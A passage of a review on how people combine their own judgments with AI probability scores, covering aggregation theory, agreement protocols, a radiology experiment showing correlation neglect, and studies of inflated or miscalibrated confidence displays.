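The theorem applies to someone who knows only that her sources are calibrated, and Peng and colleagues ask what more she would need to know. She might need to know that the sources err independently. In 1785 Condorcet showed that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them, provided each is more often right than wrong. If three such jurors are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78 percent of the time.

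At the second clinic, the doctor's and the classifier's errors are independent. Each gives 0.8 to three quarters of the 16 ill patients, and nine of them get 0.8 from both, which is three quarters of three quarters. Each also gives 0.8 to a third of the nine healthy patients, and one of them gets it from both. At the first clinic the errors are related, and a doctor who assumed independence would put the chance of illness at 0.6 whenever the two disagreed, when it is really 0.4. Independence is hard to justify when a doctor and a classifier rely on the same medical record.

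She could also learn the relationship from records of past outcomes, as with the sixty patients. At either clinic, with about 65 disagreements in each direction, she would identify the right decision 95 percent of the time. Collecting that many disagreements would take about 325 patients.

In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) study someone who knows exactly how each source relates to the truth but nothing about how the sources relate to each other, and who wants the best worst-case guarantee. If there are two possible states of the world and two actions, she should use the best single source and ignore the rest. This holds whatever her utilities, so changing how much each error matters doesn't help. At the two clinics, then, no rule can guarantee more than 18, even one that chooses at random.

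Combining the two judgments can help when more actions are available. In the paper's main example, half the patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Cough occurs in 90 percent of Covid cases and 50 percent of flu cases, and fever occurs in 50 percent of Covid cases and 90 percent of flu cases, but nobody has studied the two symptoms together. Treating everyone with a cough guarantees an average of 8.5 per patient, treating everyone without a fever guarantees 6.5, and no rule based on both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, using cough to decide the Covid treatment and fever to decide the flu treatment guarantees 17, compared with 15 when one symptom decides both.

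The theorem also fails if the aim is an accurate probability rather than a correct decision. The Brier score of the average of two forecasts is

(mean of the two Brier scores) − ¼ × (average squared difference between the forecasts)

so averaging is never worse than the worse of the two, whether or not they are calibrated. At both clinics, the doctor and the classifier each have a Brier score of 0.192, and their average has 0.176. At the first clinic, as with the sixty patients, averaging improves the probabilities while reducing the number of correct decisions, here from 18 to 17.

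### Exchanging predictions over several rounds

So far each source has given only one number. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) let the person and the model respond to each other. The model makes a prediction, the person replies with her own, the model revises its prediction, and so on until their predictions are within a small distance ε of each other. Then the outcome is revealed to both, and they go on to the next case.

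The idea goes back to Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a weaker condition, *conversation calibration*. If cases are grouped by one party's prediction and the prediction the other party gave just before it, the outcomes in each group must match the newer prediction on average. This must hold in every round.

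Suppose the classifier opens with 0.4 for some patients at the first clinic. Of these patients, only two in five of those the doctor would have rated 0.8 are ill, so she cannot answer 0.8 for them. If she meets the condition and makes full use of her own impression, she answers 0.4. When she and the classifier both start at 0.8, she answers 1. After this one reply they are right about 19 patients, and the same procedure also gets 19 right at the second clinic.

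If both parties are conversation-calibrated, after enough cases they agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of them, in at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds. This happens because every large disagreement improves accuracy. If the classifier gives 0.4 and the doctor answers 0.7, 70 percent of such patients are ill, and replacing 0.4 with 0.7 lowers the mean squared error for them by 0.3², or 0.09. The error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements must eventually stop.

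Two parties may need up to 2,000 rounds of conversation per case to agree within ε = 0.1 on all but a fraction δ = 0.1 of cases. Learning to do this could take on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, or about a billion. These are worst-case limits, and real conversations could be far shorter. If the parties exchange only recommended actions, the limit on rounds falls to the order of 1/(εδ), or about 100.

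Collina and colleagues give a method for converting any existing model into one that meets the condition, but they assume that the person can meet it unaided. They guarantee that the final predictions are at least as accurate as the model's first prediction and the person's first reply. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the person has already seen the model's prediction when she replies. A doctor who merely repeats what a calibrated classifier tells her satisfies the condition, and the two agree at once without using anything she knows.

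Even people who use what they know can agree too early. Suppose a patient is ill if exactly one of two tests is positive, and each test is independently positive half the time. The doctor knows one result and the classifier uses the other. Both estimates of the probability of illness are one half, so they agree immediately, although the two results together would show for certain whether the patient is ill.

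*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, deals with both problems. It requires each party to predict as well as any rule in some class that uses only that party's information. This must hold within every group of cases that share the party's current prediction and the other party's last one. The paper also assumes that whenever a rule based on the combined information beats a constant forecast, some rule based on one party's information also beats that forecast, if only slightly. The final predictions are then as accurate as the best rule in the combined class. Linear rules satisfy the assumption, so two parties can match the best linear rule on their pooled data without showing each other the data. The assumption fails for the two tests, because neither result is useful on its own.

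According to *Collaborative Prediction*, its method gets around the result of Peng and colleagues because the parties interact. This is only part of the explanation, since the parties also learn from outcomes how their predictions relate, and at the two clinics that knowledge alone would be enough. But conversation can help when records of the opening forecasts aren't enough. The paper gives an example in which every relationship is linear, yet no function of the two opening forecasts comes close to the best forecast from the pooled data.

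The first tests of conversation calibration used language models, not people. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different halves of the map of a small maze and had them exchange messages before each move. With three of the four OpenAI models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. The researchers then corrected each stated probability based on its value and the previous message. After four rounds, this at least doubled the share of mazes solved compared with uncorrected probabilities.

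Some of that gain depended little on subtle differences in confidence. The correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time, and for one model, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better. Shi and colleagues also prove that exchanging only actions can waste information. In one constructed problem, every message repeats the first speaker's opening choice, and the final decision differs from the best one in a quarter of cases. If the speakers exchange exact probabilities instead, they recover all the relevant information.

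### Knowing something about the errors

A person may know more about her sources than that they are calibrated and still not know how they jointly relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder assume that she knows how reliable she is and how closely the AI's signal follows her own forecast, which she can easily check by comparing many of the AI's forecasts with hers. She doesn't know how closely the AI's signal follows the truth, because outcomes are hard to observe. As the previous section explained, she can still be sure of a gain if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with hers.

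For positively correlated errors they give an exact condition. Let θ be the truth and H her forecast, scaled so that it is her best estimate of θ. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the AI's errors and her own. Giving the AI some positive weight is sure to reduce her mean squared error exactly when

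γ < δ × Var(H | θ)/Var(H).

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in θ that her forecast leaves unexplained, so the better her forecast, the less shared error she can tolerate. Suppose θ and the AI's signal both have variance 1, δ is 0.4, and her forecast explains half the variation in θ. The limit on γ is then 0.2, and if γ is 0.1, she can guarantee a reduction in her error of (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, or 2 percent. If her forecast explained 80 percent of the variation and γ were still 0.1, the limit would be 0.08 and she would have no guarantee.

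These assumptions also allow a simpler version of the condition. Even in the worst case she considers possible, the AI's signal must have a higher covariance with the truth than with her forecast, because an AI that mostly agrees with her may be repeating her mistakes.

The same condition is enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund an experiment. The decision-maker overrules her own choice only when even a pessimistic reading of the AI's signal supports doing so. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because she knows some limits on how her errors and the AI's can be related. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) similarly derives a critical correlation between errors above which no method of combining the two judgments beats the better one.

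Byun and Wilder measured two positive correlations between human and AI errors, 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 in the social science experiments. The 0.96 may be unreliable. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, but answering 50 percent to every question would give an error of at most 0.25. Experienced forecasters are unlikely to be that bad. Some outcomes may have been coded the wrong way round, which would also inflate the correlation. The 0.22 does not have this problem.

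Prompting changed the correlations unpredictably. The only success among 12 combinations of prompt and task was the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments, which lowered the correlation to −0.34. On ForecastBench the same approach only lowered it to 0.50, but it also halved GPT-5's error, another sign that something was wrong with the data. A prompt that asked the model to predict human errors and correct for them raised the ForecastBench correlation to 0.995. That prompt included a summary of the human forecasts, which may have pulled the model's answers toward them.

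Byun and Wilder also tested whether a relationship learned on some topics holds for others. They fitted a weighted combination of human and AI forecasts to all but one topic, then tested it on the topic they had left out. For experiments on agenda setting, the combination was as accurate as one fitted to that topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, its mean squared error was about six times as large, 0.0029 compared with 0.0005.

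## What do people do when they are shown a model's probabilities?

If a doctor knew exactly how her judgment and the score jointly relate to the truth, she could only expect to gain from seeing the score. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how close professionals come to this ideal by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

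### The radiology experiment

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which gave four conditions. The AI, CheXpert, is an image classifier from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 X-rays and uses only the image.

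For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the space around it. Most participants saw each patient only once. But 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could compare each of these 68 radiologists' answers about the same patient with and without the AI.

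Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience, as the standard of correctness. Each specialist saw the X-ray and the patient's history, then stated a probability for every finding. A finding counted as present if the average of the five was above one half, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. In about 30 percent of cases, the panel's average was statistically indistinguishable from one half.

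By this standard the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's score with a radiologist's own probability gave an AUROC of 0.88. The 78 percent figure depends heavily on the panel. When the researchers built the standard from other participants' judgments instead, the AI beat only 43 or 48 percent of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. When they kept only the cases on which the panel was clear, it beat 61 percent.

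The main results are average gaps between a radiologist's stated probability and either the panel's verdict (1 or 0) or the AI's score. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Gap from the panel's verdict | Gap from the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| Change from seeing the AI's score | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.040 (0.003) |
| Change from seeing the history | −0.009 (0.004) | −0.001 (0.002) |

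When shown the AI's score, the radiologists moved their probabilities almost a fifth of the way toward it, but this brought them no closer to the panel's assessments. The estimate is precise enough that an average improvement of more than about 2 percent is unlikely. Readings also took about six seconds longer with the AI.

Seeing the clinical history reduced the gap between the radiologists and the panel by 4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the 4 percent figure suggests. The panel had also seen the history, so radiologists who saw it had an advantage in agreeing with the panel. When the researchers first recalibrated each radiologist's probabilities, the benefit of the history shrank to 0.002, which could easily be due to chance.

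### Was the AI calibrated?

The paper doesn't report a check of the AI's calibration. The average AI score was about 0.31 for the patients in the largest part of the experiment, but the panel found the two main conditions in only about 15 percent of cases. If both figures cover the same findings, the AI's probabilities were on average about twice as high as they should have been.

The radiologists had little reason to suspect this. Their instructions described the AI as performing at or near expert level and included fifty X-rays with its scores. Before starting, they had to answer a true-or-false question on whether a score of 80 percent means that the AI predicts the condition in 80 cases out of 100. The experiment therefore shows that people gained nothing on average from a score with good discrimination that was presented as a probability, but it can't show that a calibrated score fails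 to help.

### Where help turned into harm

The average effect was roughly zero, but there were large effects in both directions. When the AI's score was below 0.2, seeing it brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the score was in the middle of the range, seeing it moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more decisions that the panel's verdict contradicted. There were too few cases with scores above 0.8 to tell the effect there.

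The researchers also sorted cases by the probability the radiologist had given without the AI. Radiologists did better with the AI when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent. The second result is less convincing, because some of the very low probabilities must have been low partly by chance, and a second reading of the same X-ray would tend to produce a higher one with or without the AI. Since most of these patients were healthy, the higher probability would look like a mistake.

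The measure of accuracy is also flawed, because it can get worse when a radiologist's probability gets better. Suppose she says 0.1, then changes her answer to 0.3 after seeing the AI's score, and 0.3 is correct. Among such patients, the average gap between her probability and the verdict rises from 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. (The squared error of the Brier score doesn't have this problem.) Some of the harm in the middle range could therefore be an artifact. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers estimated that an ideal user of the same information would have improved by the same measure where the radiologists got worse.

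### Two errors

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they changed their minds. It works with odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. A score counts as evidence of illness to the extent that it is more common among ill patients than among healthy ones, and the ratio of the two frequencies is its *likelihood ratio*. The model is

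log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal user has b = d = 1, so she multiplies her own odds by the likelihood ratio. She also uses the correct ratio, which is the one among patients who look the same to her. A user who forgets that she and the AI examined the same X-ray will instead use the ratio among all patients. This is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

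The version of the model with correlation neglect fitted the data far better than the versions without it. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists seem to have made two errors: they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent, and they treated it as independent when it wasn't.

Suppose 10 percent of patients are ill, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common among the ill, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. The AI's score is also 40 percent, based only on the same shadow. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the score adds no new information, so the probability is still 40 percent. If she mistakes the score for independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80 percent. If she treats patients whose probability of illness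 is above 50 percent, she will now treat everyone in this group, although 60 percent of them are healthy and she would have treated none of them without the AI.

Now suppose the AI has found a new sign in the image that is also six times as common among the ill, whatever the shadow shows. The correct probability really is 80 percent. A radiologist who gives this evidence a weight of 0.26 reaches only 51 percent, but that is still enough for her to treat, which is the right decision. If the new sign were only three times as common among the ill, the correct probability would be 67 percent and she would reach only 47 percent. She would then wrongly decide not to treat, as she would have without the AI.

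Underweighting alone can keep a score from helping, but it can't make the score harmful. As long as she gives her own judgment full weight (d = 1), her probability moves in the right direction and stops short of the correct one. If it crosses her decision threshold, the correct probability is also past that threshold, so any change the score makes to her decision is an improvement. Correlation neglect can make her decision worse, because her probability may move too far or in the wrong direction.

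A radiologist can move her estimate in the wrong direction because the same score can be evidence for or against illness, depending on what she sees in the X-ray. Suppose the AI gives a score of 0.3 when only 15 percent of patients are ill. On its own, this is evidence of illness. But if she can see a shadow for which the AI usually gives 0.6, she should treat 0.3 as evidence against illness. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how someone would respond to the AI's score if they ignored the fact that the AI and the radiologist had seen the same X-ray. They then compared the change in the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the panel's with the change an ideal user would have achieved.

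| Effect of treating the score as independent | Share of readings | Change for radiologists | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists improved in the first group and got worse in the other two, and the three effects almost exactly cancel out. The fitted model correctly predicts whether they improved or got worse in each group, but it predicts an improvement of only 0.018 in the first, which leaves most of the actual improvement unexplained.

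The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for correlation neglect. When the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' own probabilities before fitting the model, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the radiologists appear to have underweighted the AI's evidence hardly any more than their own. Correlation neglect still gave the best fit. The value of d also matters because the argument that underweighting is harmless requires d to be exactly 1. With d = 0.88, a radiologist who starts at 18 percent would move to 21 percent after seeing an uninformative score, and if her threshold for treatment is 20 percent, she would treat for no reason.

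A simpler explanation, which Agarwal and colleagues don't test, is that radiologists trusted miscalibrated scores. Their analysis converts the scores to observed frequencies before calculating likelihood ratios, so it assumes that radiologists know what each score means. If a score of 0.3 meant a 10 percent chance of illness, a radiologist who took it at face value would raise her probability when she should not. When the AI's score was between 0.2 and 0.6, the radiologists did raise their probabilities on average, while an ideal user would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues rule out the possibility that radiologists simply report whichever probability is higher, because radiologists lowered theirs when the AI's score was very low. They don't consider the possibility that radiologists move part of the way toward the displayed score. If the scores were as inflated as the averages suggest,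 trust in them could explain some of the apparent correlation neglect.

If correlation neglect explains the radiologists' behavior, telling them to trust the AI more would be a mistake, because underweighting its score partly protects them from counting the same evidence twice. In the example of the shared shadow, a radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 raises her estimate from 40 to 51 percent, while one who gives it full weight raises hers to 80 percent.

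### Dividing the cases

A radiologist who made ideal use of the AI's score should see it in every case where her time is worth its cost. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best way to divide cases between the AI and actual radiologists. Depending on the AI's score, a case could go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the score. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a missed condition was typically about twice as bad as a false alarm, which means acting when the probability of the condition is above one third.

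For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. If it costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs so much that radiologists' time hardly matters, they should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of these they should not see the AI's score. This is because when the score is close to zero, seeing it helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better still. When the score is in the middle, the radiologist does better than the AI, and does best without seeing the score. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the best division leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 of their time per case.

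If a hospital adopted this division, its radiologists would work under different conditions from those the researchers studied. A radiologist who knows that she receives only cases with uncertain AI scores can infer something about the score in each case, and she may read the X-rays differently. The researchers leave this problem to later work. The division also depends on how these radiologists used the score, which might improve with practice or better training.

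Radiologists change how they respond to an AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags likely clots. They rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first but only 12 percent by the second year, though some radiologists still rejected about half and others almost none. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and patient mortality didn't change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54 percent of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

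The experiment's averages also obscure differences between radiologists. About 48 percent improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. But Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense, since someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong can better judge when to rely on the AI.

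### Double counting as the AI improves

CheXpert is an old system, which leaves open whether a better AI would solve the problem. Amin and colleagues worked out what correlation neglect does as an AI improves, using a model of overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In their model, the person knows how reliable each source is but treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, so she counts every shared cue twice.

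Suppose a doctor's general knowledge is worth as much as 20 cues, and she has 20 more about this patient. If each cue has an error variance of 1, her mean squared error is 1/40 = 0.0250. An AI now gives her the average of ten cues, of which she already has eight. She thinks that she has 50 cues, but she has only 42, and eight of them have double weight. Her error is

(8 × 2² + 34 × 1²)/50² = 0.0264

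so she does worse than before, even though the AI has given her two new cues. An ideal user would have reduced the error slightly, to 0.0246.

A single new cue would reduce the doctor's error from 0.0250 to 0.0244, and counting one of her own cues twice would raise it to 0.0256. The benefit and the harm are almost equal, so a weak AI helps her if she already has fewer than half of its cues and harms her if she has more than half. A stronger AI can overcome the harm, but by then it may be good enough to do better without her. For this doctor, the best arrangement depends on the overlap and on how many cues the AI uses:

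| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.3) | never | up to 43 cues | 44 cues or more |
| Intermediate (0.6) | fewer than 8 cues | 9 to 24 cues | 25 cues or more |
| High (0.8) | fewer than 20 cues | never | more than 20 cues |

With low overlap, the AI helps her from the start. With intermediate overlap, the hospital should withhold the AI's estimate from her at first and show it to her later. With high overlap, she and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. For this doctor, high overlap begins at three quarters. In general, the boundary is ½ + h/(2(g + h)), where h is the number of cues she has about the patient and g is what her general knowledge is worth.

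Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep double counting the information they share with it. But this doesn't always follow in their own model, because the AI can use only the cues it has access to, such as those in the medical record. Suppose the record contains 20 cues, and the doctor knows ten of them plus ten others that she learned from the patient. The AI would need more than 28 cues to do better alone than she does with its help, and it can never have more than 20. A doctor with enough information of her own therefore remains useful even if she double counts everything she shares with the AI.

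The model fits the radiology experiment only loosely. Radiologists and CheXpert look at the same image, so a high overlap is likely, and one might expect an average effect close to zero near the boundary between harm and help. But the doctor in the model gives the AI's estimate full weight, while the radiologists gave it much less, so the boundaries in the table would not apply to them. Wherever the exact boundaries lie, the model implies that developers who want to help experts should train an AI to predict what the experts miss, even if this doesn't make the AI more accurate on its own.

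### Evidence from other tasks

The radiologists' failure to gain was part of a wider pattern, at least with earlier AI systems. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly larger gains.

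The standard in that comparison is high, since someone who moves her estimate halfway toward that of a more accurate AI may improve a great deal on her own judgment and still do worse than the AI alone. The radiology result is more discouraging, because the radiologists on average did no better with the AI than without it.

One response is to keep the person's and the AI's judgments separate and let a program choose between them, using the AI's confidence to decide when to ask a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) tried this on tasks ranging from graduate-level science questions to detecting whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the people were 420 paid non-experts. The AI's confidence was its probability that its own answer was correct, which the researchers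 calibrated on a separate part of the data using isotonic regression (the pool-adjacent-violators method).

On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3 percent, about four more questions than the AI alone, a difference well within the range of chance. On 8.9 percent of the questions the participants were right and the AI was wrong, so a program that always chose correctly between them would have reached about 78 percent.

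In the deception tasks, the AI's confidence could not have shown people which of its answers were right. The AI judged 306 transcripts and was right about 77 percent of them. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing its confidence, about half of them with a calibration step. Calibration brought the expected calibration error down to about 0.05, but none of the 39 had an AUROC above 0.523 for separating right answers from wrong ones, which is barely better than chance. A score like this is close to calibrated but carries almost no information about individual answers, much like giving every patient the overall rate of illness. Recalibration can't fix this, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

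On 191 questions from across the whole collection, chosen because the AI was least sure of them, its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.81. According to the paper's abstract, the gains were small because the AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, but this explanation fits the deception tasks much better than the rest. On the other tasks, the main problem was that people seldom knew the answer when the AI didn't.

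For questions on which the AI was unsure, Xu and colleagues also showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI alone. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The researchers see this as a sign that people rely on the AI too much. That conclusion is stronger than the results justify, since useful advice should help most when it is right, and people did no worse when it was wrong. But participants rarely used the suggestions to catch the AI's mistakes.

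In everyday use of language models, people often see no probability and judge from an answer's wording how far to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. With the models' usual explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were right, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence, both gaps between readers and models narrowed. A model's internal probability can therefore be well calibrated while its readers' confidence is not, because the text they see doesn't convey that probability.

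## Can a less calibrated score serve people better?

If people predictably give a score too little weight, a designer could exaggerate it to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* and found that people's answers became more accurate. The exaggerated score was deliberately miscalibrated, so the result seems to count against calibrating scores that people will use.

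### Inflated confidence

Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions from one of the four tasks mentioned earlier, about paintings, cities, sarcasm or incomes. (Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez later used this group's data to test human-alignment.) Participants marked each answer on a slider whose midpoint meant "unsure", then saw the advice as a second marker and could move their own. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' unaided answers. It was right about 90 percent of the time on paintings, 87 percent on cities, and 78 percent on sarcasm and incomes. Without advice, participants were right 64 to 73 percent of the time.

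People moved their marker after only about half of the advice. The researchers therefore modeled the response in two stages: *activation*, whether a person changes her answer at all, and *integration*, how far she moves if she does. They trained a small neural network for each stage on the responses of 246 people, then looked for the display that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. If A is the log odds of the original score, the display shows a score with log odds

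sign(A) × (α|A| + β), where α and β are at least 0.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the score does not change. A larger α stretches the scores away from one half, and β adds a fixed amount of confidence to every recommendation. With α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 60 percent becomes 80 percent, and every recommendation shows at least 73 percent confidence. The recommended answer never changes. The best-fitting β was large, which suggests that people tend to ignore advice shown with low confidence.

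New participants then saw either the original or the inflated advice. In the United States, the inflated advice improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. In Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain in the two countries together is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but each British figure compares groups of only about 25 people, so the size of each British gain is very uncertain.

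Inflation helped because people were neglecting advice that was better than their own judgment. If a person's errors and the AI's were independent, the AI would be right and the person wrong on 33 of 100 questions about paintings, while the person would be right and the AI wrong on 6. For incomes, the figures would be 23 and 15. Pushing people toward the AI could therefore help much more on paintings than on incomes, and the gains were larger for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks.

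It is less clear that the original advice was calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.074 over all four tasks, but with only 128 questions, a perfectly calibrated score could show an error that large by chance. Averages of many people's probabilities also tend to be too cautious. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the average advice, with wrong advice counted as negative, was similar in all four tasks, although the advice's accuracy ranged from 78 to 90 percent. This suggests that the advice was more cautious, relative to its accuracy, on paintings and cities, so inflating it may have partly corrected its calibration in the tasks where inflation helped most.

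In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) also distorted scores, but to correct for how people weigh probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice from behavioral economics, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the study's formula, people treat a stated 90 percent as 79 percent and a stated 10 percent as 17 percent. A display that corrects for this would show about 90 percent when the calibrated probability is 79 percent.

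They tested the idea on forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Calibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but calibration alone did not make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely. Adding the correction did, although people did not say they trusted the model more. However, the rain task could not show whether closer agreement made decisions better. Participants said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and no answer was right or wrong because nobody had told them how bad it would be to get wet.

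### When confident advice is wrong

Inflated confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right on about 26 percent.

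The researchers counted the AI's confidence as calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, which happened on eight puzzles. On seven others it was the wrong way round. Advice improved accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95 percent interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). They report people's errors as odds, which convert to these percentages:

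| | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, AI wrong: person ends up wrong | 32% | 12% |
| Person wrong at first, AI right: person stays wrong | 35% | 86% |

Fregosi and colleagues think this partly contradicts the case for distortion. But calibration is a property of a set of answers, and they apply the term to single answers. A perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment is about discrimination, since it compares labels that separate right answers from wrong ones with labels that do the opposite. The inflated scores from 2022 kept their original order, so they discriminated as well as the scores they replaced.

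The percentages even give exaggeration some support. When the AI was right and the person wrong, 65 percent of people reached the right answer if the AI was highly confident, compared with 14 percent if it was only slightly confident, a gain of 51 percentage points. When the AI was wrong and the person right, high confidence raised the share of people misled by only 20 points. The AI was right about twice as often as people working alone, so an AI that always expressed high confidence would probably have helped more than one that always expressed low confidence. (Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles themselves.)

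Inflating the score is less likely to help when the AI is no better than its user, or when the user already counts shared evidence twice. The radiologists who double-counted evidence were partly protected because they gave the AI's score too little weight, and an inflated score would remove some of that protection.

### Confidence is contagious

A displayed score can also change how confident people are in their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone's income was above $50,000. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. On the questions people answered with it, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and its average confidence was 80.4 percent, so overall its confidence closely matched its accuracy.

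During the middle block, participants stated their confidence in each answer before they saw the AI's confidence. Their average confidence still moved toward the AI's, and it remained closer after the AI was gone. This happened whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision itself. Immediate feedback on which answers were right weakened the effect. No group worked through all three blocks without an AI, so practice may explain some of the change.

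The AI's confidence fit its own accuracy but was too high for the participants, who were right only 64 percent of the time. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence made their calibration worse. In the first block, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later blocks.

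When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse-calibrated confidence rejected its correct advice more often and gave less accurate final answers. An exaggerated score could therefore persuade people at first but make them too sure of themselves to listen later. Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident people a less confident AI instead.

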